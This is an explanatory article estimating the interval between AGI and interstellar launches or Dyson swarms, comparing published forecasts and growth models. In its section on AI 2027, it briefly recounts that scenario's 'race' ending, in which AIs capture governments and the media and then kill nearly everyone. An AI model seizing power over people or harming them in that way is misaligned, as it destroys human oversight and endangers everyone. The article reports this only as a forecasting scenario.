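# How Soon After AGI Interstellar Expansion Could Begin

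## What the forecast measures and the terms it uses

Interstellar expansion is the spread of a civilization, or of machines it builds, from its home star to other stars. Some forecasters tie its start to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all cognitive work at least as well as top human experts. They think AGI would do the scientific and engineering work that starships require, and that the open question is how long everything else would take.

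Estimates range from a couple of years to centuries. In a passage quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, expects a population of superhuman AI agents to develop near-light-speed spacecraft "a year or two" after it starts inventing new technology. On the forecasting site Metaculus, will_aldred's question *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (2024) had a forecast of 0.3% from 46 people in November 2025. A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) repeats an older suggestion that a civilization needs a few hundred to a few thousand years to get from radio to interstellar flight.

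These claims conflict less than they seem to because they time different events. Cotra's claim is about when a technology exists. The Metaculus question is about whether anyone has started building one particular thing, and a technology can exist for a long time before anyone pays to use it. The third figure counts from radio, which humans have had for more than a century. People also disagree about the effects of AGI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra traced many quarrels about AI to different views of how far AGI would speed up science and manufacturing. Nobody can tell how large that disagreement is from forecasts of different events.

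### Where the clock starts

The earliest candidate for the starting point is the full automation of AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define this roughly as the point when a company would sooner rely on its automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. Such a system need not know anything about foundries or rocket engines. They call a broader system that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is close to AGI as defined above. They expect full automation of AI research in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The choice of starting point therefore matters little in their forecast, though it matters more to anyone who doubts that automated AI research would speed up further AI progress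 so quickly.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The expert survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Greatly" has no threshold, so any interval measured from superintelligence has an imprecise starting point.

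These milestones cover only cognitive work, but building a probe also takes physical work. Robots that can replace manual labour will probably come later. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) gives several reasons: physical tasks are more varied, data about them is expensive to collect, and the real world adds frictions that are absent in software. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful model as soon as it is trained, whereas Forethought expects that even a perfected humanoid robot would take years to reach production in the millions.

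Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes a more demanding milestone, an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. She thinks this is plausible within five to ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, debating her in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, thinks it might never happen. Her milestone includes the mines, factories and chip plants as well as the robots that run them. This milestone may be the most informative starting point for forecasting interstellar expansion, because a probe that copies itself at another star has to do much the same thing on a smaller scale, without help.

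The length of the wait depends on which milestone it is measured from, even if the predicted dates stay the same. As an example with invented dates, suppose AI research runs without humans in 2028, AGI follows in 2029, robots can take over manual work in 2035, and the first probe leaves in 2045. The wait is then 17 years from the first milestone, 16 from the second, and 10 from the third.

Forecasters in real debates also give dates for different events. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Because superintelligence and full automation are different events, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree much less than the 13-year gap suggests. For the same event, an intelligence explosion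 that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil gives a probability of around 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%.

The interval is the time from AGI to a named milestone in space. Its length depends more on the choice of milestone than on the choice of starting point.

### Where the clock stops

The easiest end point to reach is the departure of a flyby probe, which passes another star without stopping. The next easiest is the first interstellar launch, meaning the first departure of a self-replicating probe, which stops at another star and builds copies of itself from local material.

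A craft that stops at another star needs far more mass at launch than one that flies past. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated in *Eternity in six hours* that using a nuclear fission rocket to bring a 30-gram payload to rest from half the speed of light would require a launch mass of about 31 tonnes, a million times the payload. A flyby probe needs no fuel for braking, but it doesn't start any further expansion. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* points out that a craft that settles another system would likely set off an expansion that propagates itself, so its departure should be dated separately.

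The two swarm milestones are a full swarm, which captures most of the Sun's output, and a partial swarm, which captures some fraction of it. The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10^26 watts, about 19 trillion times the rate at which humans use primary energy (fuel and power before conversion losses), which is roughly 20 terawatts, or 2 × 10^13 watts. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) uses the term "Dyson Limit" for the moment when a civilization's energy demand equals the Sun's entire output. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* uses a 0.1% swarm as its example and says it would provide 700 million times the energy of Earth, which is too low. A thousandth of the Sun's output is 19 billion times human energy use, and still more than 6 billion times if the collectors lose two thirds of the light. Forecasts about "a Dyson swarm" that don't specify the fraction could therefore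 describe swarms that differ a thousandfold in the energy they capture, and a question about a swarm "under construction" sets an even lower bar.

The last two end points are the settlement of nearby stars and of the galaxy. Travel takes up most of the time needed to reach either one. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.2 light years away, so a craft would take 42 years to get there at a tenth of light speed and more than eight at half light speed. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across. Even at half light speed, a probe from Earth would need about 150,000 years to reach the far side, and Armstrong and Sandberg cite estimates of 50 million to a billion years for slower ships that spread across the galactic disk.

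Some people confuse departure with arrival. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that humans travelling to the stars and colonizing the galaxy "will begin to happen in 2030". Futurism's *Galaxy Brain* replied that even a ship travelling at light speed could not reach Proxima Centauri in the years remaining. That is correct, but Hassabis's prediction only requires a ship to depart, and the case against a departure by 2030 has to rest on how long the ship would take to design and build.

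### Launch first or swarm first

The choice to list the launch before the swarm is contested. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, the swarm comes before the launch. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* also puts a contest for the Sun's energy before any contest for the galaxy.

Armstrong and Sandberg want a swarm because they plan to send probes to every galaxy within reach, which takes more than 200 million craft even in the smallest rocket-powered version of their plan. A single probe needs far less energy. By their figures, a 35-tonne fission craft at half light speed carries 4.87 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy. That is about nine months of present human energy use, or seven hours' worth for an economy with a thousand times as much power. Losses in the launcher would perhaps double the energy needed. Supplying the energy for one launch therefore does not require a swarm,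 although the launcher must also deliver that energy quickly and to a very small target.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) offers an intermediate position. It ties interstellar seeding to a threshold of autonomous industry in space, past which sending probes becomes rational. An economy could cross that threshold long before it had surrounded the Sun with collectors. Whether probes or collectors come first probably depends as much on motive as on engineering, because collectors near the Sun give energy to whoever builds them, while a probe returns nothing to its senders for years at least.

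### Growth, waiting and possibility

Doubling time is how long an economy, a robot population or an energy supply takes to double. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* summarizes an estimate by Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, that an economy in which machines supply all the labour would double roughly once a year. Getting from 20 terawatts to the Sun's whole output takes about 44 doublings, which is 44 years at one a year and less than four years at one a month. A swarm at 0.1% of full size needs only ten more doublings to be complete. These figures assume that growth stays exponential throughout, which it may not.

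Serial time is time that more or faster workers cannot shorten. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, Binder gives the example of a solar field that goes into service at sunset and produces nothing until sunrise, however many robots built it. Losing a night matters little when the doubling time is a year, but a test that has to run for ten years would be a significant delay.

Exploratory engineering means working out from known physics what future technology could do, without saying when it will exist. In 1903 the Russian rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for rocket motion and calculated that liquid fuels could carry a craft off the Earth while gunpowder could not. His equation could not predict when this would happen, and the first rocket reached space 41 years later, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI presents him as a success story but concedes that it selected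 its examples to make the point.

The same caution applies to Armstrong and Sandberg, who call their work exploratory engineering. They calculate that machines could take Mercury apart to build a swarm in 31 years and 85 days. But they count from when the self-replicating machinery already exists, and they assume only that humans will plausibly have such machinery, and AI, at some point in "the next few millennia". Anyone who adds the 31 years to a date for AGI is therefore assuming that AGI delivers the machinery at once.

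To close this gap, Epoch AI proposes that a forecaster define one technology concretely, state the AI workers' abilities, number and speed, and then estimate the time or resources they would need. Epoch AI could think of only one public example, Binder's work on energy.

### What fills the interval

Four things have to happen between AGI and a launch. Research has to turn known physics into working designs. Industry has to grow until it can build the probe and whatever launches it. Testing has to show that the craft will work for decades with nobody to repair it. And someone has to want the launch, be able to pay for it, and either get permission or go ahead without it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats research and industry separately, as a technology explosion and an industrial explosion. In an industrial explosion, the growth of physical production accelerates rapidly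 once machines can build more machines without human labour.

Estimates often leave out whether anyone will choose to expand. Armstrong and Sandberg explicitly assume a humanity with a "collective burning desire" to colonise the universe, and add that such extraordinary focus on one goal is unlikely in practice. Their result describes what could happen, whereas the Metaculus forecasters had to predict what will happen, allowing for the possibility that nobody tries. They could therefore give a low probability even if the engineering would take little time.

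The four durations overlap, so adding them up overstates the time to launch. Suppose research takes five years, industrial growth six and permission four, all starting at AGI, and testing takes another three once research has produced a finished design. The durations add up to eighteen years, but the launch happens after eight, because research followed by testing is the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence. Engineers call that chain the critical path. In this example, cutting a year from testing would bring the launch forward by a year, while doubling the speed of industrial growth would not change the launch date.

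The parts of the interval also affect each other. Forethought expects some research to speed up only after the industrial explosion has begun, because experiments need equipment that has to be built first. A government might refuse permission until it has seen test results, in which case the two delays would run one after the other. The critical path also depends on the milestone. Industrial growth may hardly matter for a single flyby probe but determine the date of a full swarm. For the settlement of distant stars, almost the entire interval is flight time.

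## Published estimates and what each one assumes

Hardly anyone has published an estimate of the time from AGI to the first interstellar launch. Most of the available estimates are for related milestones, such as a working starship design or the early stages of a Dyson swarm. The most detailed timeline is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027 and machines have put trillions of tons of planetary material into orbit around the Sun by 2035. The essay *The future will be weirder than that* estimates that superhuman AI would take about five years to develop self-replicating probes. By contrast, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in a 2025 debate with Cotra titled *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, expected AI to transform the economy gradually, over decades. The table also includes Cotra's claim about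 near-light-speed craft, two Metaculus questions, and the dates given by Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance.

| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Interval | Method | Chief assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, quoted by Epoch AI | Superhuman AI agents start inventing technology | Near-light-speed craft developed | 1–2 years | Judgement | A shortage of able workers is the main thing holding technology back |
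| *The future will be weirder than that* | Superhuman AI | Self-replicating probes developed | About 5 years | 500 years of progress divided by 100 | All the work speeds up 100 times |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Superintelligence | Trillions of tons in solar orbit | About 7 years | Scenario, with growth rates from analogies | Nobody can stop the AIs |
| Jordan Stone | No fixed start; the dates move with AGI | Full Dyson swarm | Work starts 2035–2060 and takes 20–60 years | Unpublished model and judgement | Someone builds as fast as possible |
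| will_aldred's Metaculus question | AGI | Dyson swarm under construction | 0.3% chance within 5 years | Pooled forecasts of 46 people | None in common; each forecaster has their own |
| Related Metaculus question | AGI | A craft overtakes Voyager 1 | 0.8% chance within 5 years | Pooled forecasts of 40 people | None in common; each forecaster has their own |
| Narayanan, in Cotra and Narayanan | No single starting point | Economic transformation; no space milestone | Decades | Argument from how organizations adopt technology | Adoption sets the pace |

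None of these rows dates the departure of a self-replicating probe. The Voyager question comes closest, since it at least requires something to leave.

### Estimates of a few years

Epoch AI splits Cotra's claim into two steps: automated AI research quickly produces AIs far better than human experts, and enough of those AIs can then build science-fiction technology in a couple of years. Epoch AI has done empirical work on the first step and finds it quite plausible. The second step assumes that technology advances slowly today mainly because the world has too few brilliant workers, and almost nobody has checked this for a particular machine.

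Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, places her claim within a range of views. She imagines that AI takes over all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft in 2028, and asks how many years of progress, at the pace of the last two decades, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fastest view, AI would first spend some months improving itself, while physical technology hardly changed. It would then create near-light-speed craft, which would have taken humans centuries, in months, weeks or even days. On the view that people call slow, AI cannot improve that quickly until the chip plants and everything that supplies them are also automated, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt that AI threatens human survival expect no such acceleration.

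The estimate of a year or two falls between the fast and slow views, but it is imprecise because "develop" could mean finishing a design or building a working craft. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra expected AI that beats every human expert at remote computer work in the early 2030s. She allowed perhaps another year or two before such AIs had enough robots to run and repair chip factories and gather the raw materials. A design on a computer would not have to wait for that industry, but a working starship might. If it does, and then takes another year or two, the interval from AGI is more like two to four years.

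The passage that Epoch AI quotes contains no calculation for the spacecraft. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, agrees that arguments about superintelligence are speculative but denies that this is a reason to dismiss them. Her example is the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius, who estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, probably about eighty years before scientists reached even a rough consensus. Others could check the number Arrhenius worked out, but nobody can yet check the estimate of a year or two in the same way.

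Self-replicating probes are possible in theory, and *The future will be weirder than that* assumes that another 500 years of ordinary science would be enough to build them. AI working 100 times as fast would therefore need five years, "maybe more, maybe less". Both the 500 years and the 100-fold speedup are guesses. The 500 years may well be too many, since the essay picks a span that should be ample. If 100 years of human work would be enough, AI would need only one year.

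The factor of 100 is the weaker input. If a tenth of the 500 years is spent building equipment and waiting for experiments, and none of this can be sped up, those 50 years remain, the other 450 shrink to four and a half, and the total is over 54 years instead of five. If only a hundredth of the work can't be sped up, the total is about ten years. An error of a few percentage points in the share that can't be sped up matters more than whether AI thinks 100 or 1,000 times as fast as people.

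### How AI 2027 gets into space

*AI 2027* describes the industrial steps that the shorter estimates skip. In its scenario, superintelligent AIs in 2028 direct human workers in special economic zones, where the American and Chinese governments have waived most regulation. Existing factories switch to making robots, which help build better factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. On its own, this robot economy would double in about a year, and trade with the human economy speeds its growth. By late 2029 it is building what space exploration requires. Robots begin spreading through the solar system in 2030, roughly three years after superintelligence, and trillions of tons of material are in orbit about four or five years after that.

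The scenario includes no calculation behind the trillions of tons, but a rough check is possible. Lifting one trillion tonnes clear of Earth's gravity takes at least 6.3 × 10^22 joules, or about a century of present human energy use. Lifting it from Mercury, where gravity is weaker, takes about 14 years' worth. If the robot economy starts 2030 with an energy supply equal to present human use, and that supply doubles every year, it will have used about 45 years' worth by 2035. If the supply doubles every six months, it will have used about 740 years' worth. Lifting three trillion tonnes from Mercury would take nearly all the slower economy's energy, while the faster one could lift the same mass from Earth with less than half of its energy. So the 2035 figure needs a doubling time closer to six months than to a year. The authors think that is possible, and even suggest that robot economies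 might eventually double in weeks, but their evidence consists of comparisons with car factories, insects and algae.

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, political resistance barely delays the AIs. They have captured governments and the media before they need more land, and in mid-2030 they kill nearly everyone. If humans were still in charge after AGI, permits, treaties and public opposition would lengthen this timeline. According to a footnote, the AIs go into space for resources, and could get the material from Mercury and the asteroids if they wanted to preserve Earth. Those resources are all within the solar system, and this ending gives no date for a launch to another star.

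The scenario's calendar dates were always tentative. When it was published, its authors described 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI, with medians somewhat later, and thought the last stretch from competent AI engineers to superhuman AI might go up to five times faster or slower than depicted. Their forecasts have since moved back towards 2027. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which Lifland, another of the scenario's authors, co-wrote, puts the chance of AGI before 2028 at roughly 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports experts who think it may come as soon as 2027. If AGI comes two years later than in the scenario, the seven years also begin two years later, because the new dates don't change how long factories and rockets take to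 build.

### Decades for a full swarm

Stone thinks someone could start building a Dyson swarm between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when AGI arrives. He expects a full swarm to take more than 20 years but less than 60, which puts completion between 2055 and 2120. His starting years are 7 to 32 years after 2028, but that spread mostly reflects doubt about when AGI will arrive. Someone who is sure that AGI will come in 2028 should expect a narrower range, probably towards the early end.

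His construction time is based partly on a calculation. He rebuilt Armstrong and Sandberg's model, in which machines take Mercury apart in 31 years, and tried mining asteroids instead, placing the collectors closer to the Sun, accounting for the energy needed to refine materials, and changing how long each collector takes to make. He has not published the results because the work was unfinished and he worried that it might be dangerous to show that swarms are easier to build than people think. When a reader asked why the range should be 20 to 60 years, he said to treat it as "just the subjective opinion" of someone who had spent a fair amount of time on the subject. He had discussed it with Sandberg but did not know whether Sandberg would endorse the dates.

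Stone's remarks suggest that the lower limit may be too high. Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years to make each collector, which Stone calls extremely conservative. He imagines that robots available after AGI would take days to weeks. A critic told him that a million-tonne industry doubling every month would reach the mass of Mercury in about four years. The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the problem of removing waste heat. Stone replied that a scarce material might cause delays, perhaps one needed for onboard computers or the argon that ion thrusters use as propellant. A shortage could easily stretch four years to twenty, but he has not said how much of any such material a swarm would need. Another objection concerned the starting date. The critic who raised it compared the gap between present asteroid mining and the industry a swarm requires to the gap between a medieval blacksmith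 and a modern battery factory.

*AI 2027* is compatible with Stone, although it looks much faster. If one trillion tonnes of the scenario's material were all solar collectors, weighing a kilogram per square metre and orbiting at Earth's distance from the Sun, they would catch about four billionths of the Sun's light. That is some 70,000 times the energy humans use now, but a full swarm would still be 28 doublings away. At one doubling a year, the machines would finish in the early 2060s, well inside Stone's range. At one a month, they would finish before 2038. Fast and slow forecasts of a swarm therefore disagree mainly about how long growth can continue at its early pace.

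### Why some forecasters expect almost nothing in five years

On Metaculus, will_aldred's question about a swarm belongs to a set about the world five years after AGI, and the other forecasts in the set help explain the 0.3%. In November 2025, the median forecast for annual human energy consumption at that point was 422,000 terawatt-hours, with a range from 243,000 to 967,000. The median is about 2.4 times the roughly 175,000 humans use now, a little over one doubling. An economy that doubled its energy supply every year from AGI onwards would have 32 times as much energy after five years. The forecasters mostly don't expect an industrial explosion to begin in that time, and without one a swarm would be very unlikely. They also gave fusion a 20% chance of providing more than a tenth of the world's energy, so they were not ruling out large changes in technology.

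The forecasters gave the Voyager question a 0.8% chance of resolving as yes. The question is useful for interstellar travel because any craft built for interstellar flight could easily overtake Voyager 1. Voyager 1 is about one light-day from Earth and moving away at 17 kilometres a second, so a craft that left on the day AGI arrived would have to average roughly 180 kilometres a second to overtake it within five years. A flyby probe travelling at a tenth of light speed would pass it in about ten days. If Cotra were right about the year or two, and someone then built such a craft and sent it out of the solar system, the question would resolve as yes with years to spare.

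Neither figure deserves much weight on its own. The crowds were small, with 46 people on the swarm, 40 on Voyager and 28 on energy, and nobody will be able to score their forecasts for years. Each forecast also combines doubts about engineering, motive and the strength of the AGI.

In his debate with Cotra, Narayanan uses their shared example of booking travel to argue that AI can learn much of what it needs only by doing real tasks inside organizations, where mistakes are expensive and people are reluctant to be test subjects. He therefore expects a long delay between AI being able to do something in a laboratory and being allowed to do it in practice. He also doubts that anyone can usefully forecast what comes after that delay. He says people in the 1760s might have prepared sensibly for industrialization but could not have predicted electricity or computers. The same doubt, applied to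 starships, is an objection to every estimate in the table.

Cotra replies that they are asking different questions. The last job will not be automated until the most cautious hospital or law firm adopts AI, whereas the first drastic consequence of AI needs only one actor willing to go ahead. The first interstellar launch seems to fit her question better than his, since a single company or government could do it while most of the economy was still adapting. But the launch also needs mines, factories and a great deal of energy, which a cautious society could be slow to provide.

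By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, the 35-tonne craft described earlier would carry about as much energy as humanity uses in nine months. If no society will use more than a thousandth of a year's energy on one craft, energy supply must first grow almost 800-fold, which takes between nine and ten doublings. *AI 2027* puts the doubling time of the present economy at about twenty years. If Narayanan is right that growth will stay near its historical pace, and energy supply keeps up with the economy, the wait would be about 190 years. With yearly doublings, it would be less than ten. A lighter or slower craft could leave earlier in either case, but the forecast would still depend heavily on the growth rate.

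### Disagreements about facts and about words

These estimates differ partly because they define AGI differently. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel in New York where the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. Seven or eight of about ten panellists expected it by 2030. A little later, eight of the ten said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When Cotra pressed some of them, they retreated to a much weaker definition of AGI. A weaker definition puts AGI at an earlier date, which lengthens the interval between AGI and interstellar expansion. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) estimates that changing the definition can easily double or triple a forecast that is only a few years long. She defines AI research as fully automated when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than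 25% of its pace, and the 25% threshold is itself arbitrary.

Some of these forecasts can be true together because their end points also differ. Someone could accept both Cotra's estimate of a year or two for a design and the 0.8% for Voyager if they thought nobody would hurry to launch.

The disagreement about growth is factual. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra for 80,000 Hours, said informed opinion ranges from 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year to growth of more than 1,000% a year. Cotra thinks each side relies on a different stretch of history. The slower camp looks at the last 100 to 150 years, when the richest economies grew at about 2% a year and electricity, television and computers produced no visible jump. The faster camp goes back thousands of years, to when growth was perhaps 0.1% a year, and concludes that 2% is no more of a natural limit than 0.1% was. The slower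 camp also says that people have always expected the latest invention to speed everything up. The faster camp says that bottlenecks, when examined individually, might rule out 1,000% but give no reason to stop at 2% or even 10%.

Evidence could settle part of this fairly soon. Cotra would like to see measurements of output from factories that have adopted AI heavily, starting with products like solar panels and eventually including chips. In his debate with her, Narayanan agreed that his views would change substantially if AI companies began letting their systems run teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. According to Patel, Ege Erdil expects that by 2027 AI-controlled robots will be able to fold laundry and do other simple physical tasks at roughly human speed. Running a mine is much harder, but if robots can't do these simple tasks by then, the shortest estimates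 in the table will be hard to defend.

The published estimates are weakest on how difficult a self-replicating probe is to build, which more measurements of growth will not reveal. Stone's range draws on a model that nobody else can inspect, *AI 2027* takes its growth rates from analogies, and the five-year figure is one guess divided by another. Epoch AI argues that forecasters don't need to predict what a superintelligence would do, although the impossibility of doing so is the usual excuse for this weakness. They can instead assume a billion AIs that merely match top human experts and work out how long those AIs would need to build a probe. If they could finish within a few years, smarter AIs could too. Otherwise, the forecaster would at least know which part of the work requires something better than human expertise.

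## Estimating how long the research takes

A self-replicating probe needs five technologies that nobody has in working form: machines that copy themselves from raw material, a version of those machines light enough to launch, a way to accelerate it to a useful fraction of light speed, a way to stop it, and electronics that still work on arrival. None of these seems to need new physics, so the estimate depends on how long the engineering would take once AI can do the research.

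### How far each technology has come

The theory of self-replication is old. The mathematician John von Neumann described a system with one machine that builds, one that copies the instructions and one that controls the other two. Biologists later recognized similar parts in living cells. Physical versions are much more modest. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) presents six kinds of small machine, assembled from five kinds of ready-made block, that together can produce copies of themselves. These machines need a supply of blocks, while a probe at another star would have to make its parts from rock.

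A replicator has closure if it can make every part it needs from the materials around it. According to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, closure favours simple designs that use common minerals, and even a replicator on the Moon would need some asteroid material for full closure. Computer chips are probably the hardest part, because they are complex and difficult to make from common rock. NASA published a study of a self-replicating lunar factory in 1982, and nobody has built one since. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* calls full replication a "strong and dangerous requirement" and does not rely on it. A probe could, for example, bring chips from home and make everything else, but its supply of chips would limit how many copies it could build.

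Even ordinary manufacturing in space is at an early stage. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026) lists demonstrations that are only planned, such as a project by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to harden fibre composites and assemble large structures in orbit. As long as the raw material comes from Earth, rockets have to lift all of it.

Estimates of a replicator's weight vary enormously. In 1980 Robert Freitas designed an interstellar probe that would deliver a "seed" factory of about 443 tonnes, which would then spend 500 years building the industry needed to make more probes. Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram payload is about 15 million times lighter, and nobody knows how to build a replicator that small.

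Launch speeds are also far too low. A tenth of light speed is nearly 1,800 times as fast as Voyager 1. The best-known proposal is to push a thin sail with a laser. Breakthrough Starshot planned to use this method to send a craft of a few grams past a nearby star at a fifth of light speed, but the craft would have no way to stop. *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (2026) proposes using collapsed stars called pulsars instead, but they cannot help with a first launch because the nearest known ones are hundreds of light years away.

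The physicist Robert Forward proposed in 1984 that a laser sail could stop by detaching its outer part, which would reflect the beam back onto the inner part. Nobody has tried this in space. The main alternative is a rocket. Engineers ran nuclear rocket engines on the ground in the 1960s but never flew one.

Long-lived electronics are the most advanced of the five. Voyager 1 has worked since 1977, longer than the 42 years a probe would need to reach Proxima Centauri at a tenth of light speed. But engineers on Earth have had to repair its software by radio and switch off instruments to save power. At Proxima Centauri, a fault report to Earth and the reply would take more than eight years.

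### A century of progress in ten years

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI would probably produce a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. They begin with the growth of AI research effort, which they measure by the number of human researchers who could do the same work. On the trends of early 2025, the number of AIs of a given ability that the same computing power could run grew about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run them grew about 2.5-fold. Together these give 25-fold growth a year, an increase of 2,400%. The number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year, so AI research effort was growing at least 600 times as fast.

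While AI does little of the world's research, growth in AI research effort hardly affects the total. Once AI does as much research as all human researchers combined, total effort grows almost as fast as AI effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse give two scenarios for the decade after that point. In the conservative one, training runs stop getting bigger and AI does not speed up its own improvement, but research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive one, it grows 25-fold a year.

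More effort does not produce proportionally more progress. They use a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ, which they set at 0.75, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, so that 100 times as many researchers get only about 32 times as much done. The exponent β, set at 2.4, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. When the level of technology doubles, the same effort yields less than a fifth of the previous growth rate. With these values, 4% annual growth in researchers produces 1.25% annual growth in technology, which they count as the normal pace.

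Making research progress ten times as fast would take an immediate 21-fold jump in effort, followed by growth of 40% a year to make up for ideas getting harder to find. After a decade, effort would be about 620 times its starting level. If effort grows steadily instead of jumping, it has to double every year, reaching about 1,000 times its starting level by the end of the decade. The conservative scenario has 10,000 times the effort that a century of progress requires, but it yields only about three times as much progress, or more than 300 years, because returns diminish so strongly.

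They then account for research's need for laboratories and physical work. If these make up 30% of research inputs and do not grow, cognitive effort has to be almost four times larger to reach the faster pace. To be cautious, they raise the requirement tenfold, to a 10,000-fold increase over the decade. The conservative scenario still exceeds this a thousandfold. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, though it might begin a few years after AI matches human research effort.

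The argument is more convincing for technology as a whole than for starships. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that rapid progress in mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could make up for no progress in medicine or particle physics. But a self-replicating probe needs all of its parts, so it can't leave until the replicator is ready, even if the launcher and the sail already are.

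Their equation also assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments. In a footnote, they consider a model in which researchers gradually run out of work that can be done in parallel, so progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. In that model, ten million times more effort speeds up progress only about 13-fold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that it is then no longer clear that a century of progress would fit in a decade.

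### Time that more thinking cannot shorten

The simplest way to describe this limit is a formula that computer scientists know as Amdahl's law:

T = T0 × [(1 − s)/k + s]

T0 is how long the programme would take human researchers, s is the share of that time that nobody can speed up, and k is how many times faster the rest goes. If T0 is 100 years, s is 0.2 and k is 100, AI cuts 80 of those years to 0.8 and the other 20 remain, so the programme takes about 21 years.

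| Share that cannot be sped up | Rest goes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 5% | 14.5 years | 6.0 years | 5.1 years |
| 20% | 28.0 years | 20.8 years | 20.1 years |
| 40% | 46.0 years | 40.6 years | 40.1 years |

AI that works 100 times as fast as people can finish a century of research within a decade only if s, the share of the work it can't speed up, is below about 9%. If s is 20%, making the AI another ten times faster saves less than nine months, while cutting s to 5% instead saves almost 15 years.

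An estimate of s should measure the longest chain of physical steps that must happen one after another, not total laboratory time. Ten month-long furnace tests take ten months if each depends on the previous result, but only one month if ten furnaces can run them at the same time. A field can therefore spend half its working hours in the laboratory and still have a small s, if it has funding for enough laboratories.

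### Fast theory and slower experiments

AI has recently made very fast progress on problems that need no laboratory. The physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to do a calculation in particle theory that he thought was out of reach because it required so much computation. Anthropic's model Claude did it within a month, as von Hippel (2026) recounts in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*. In the same month, September 2026, AI solved one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

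Experimental science has changed less. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that about 44% of them said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. We would expect this if k is rising faster than s is falling.

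Checking results also takes time. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a protein and test it in a living system to check a prediction about it. Probe parts are more like the protein, because engineers would have to build and test them.

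The survey's scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a METR experiment in which programmers worked more slowly with AI than without it, although she did not expect that result to last. Surveys of expectations are even weaker evidence. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they were imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026).

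According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) estimates that if AI took over all non-physical research, output would increase 15- to 16-fold in fields such as computing and mathematics, but only three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work. With current AI, the gain would be about twofold in computing and 1.4-fold in chemistry. These gains are modelled and have not been observed.

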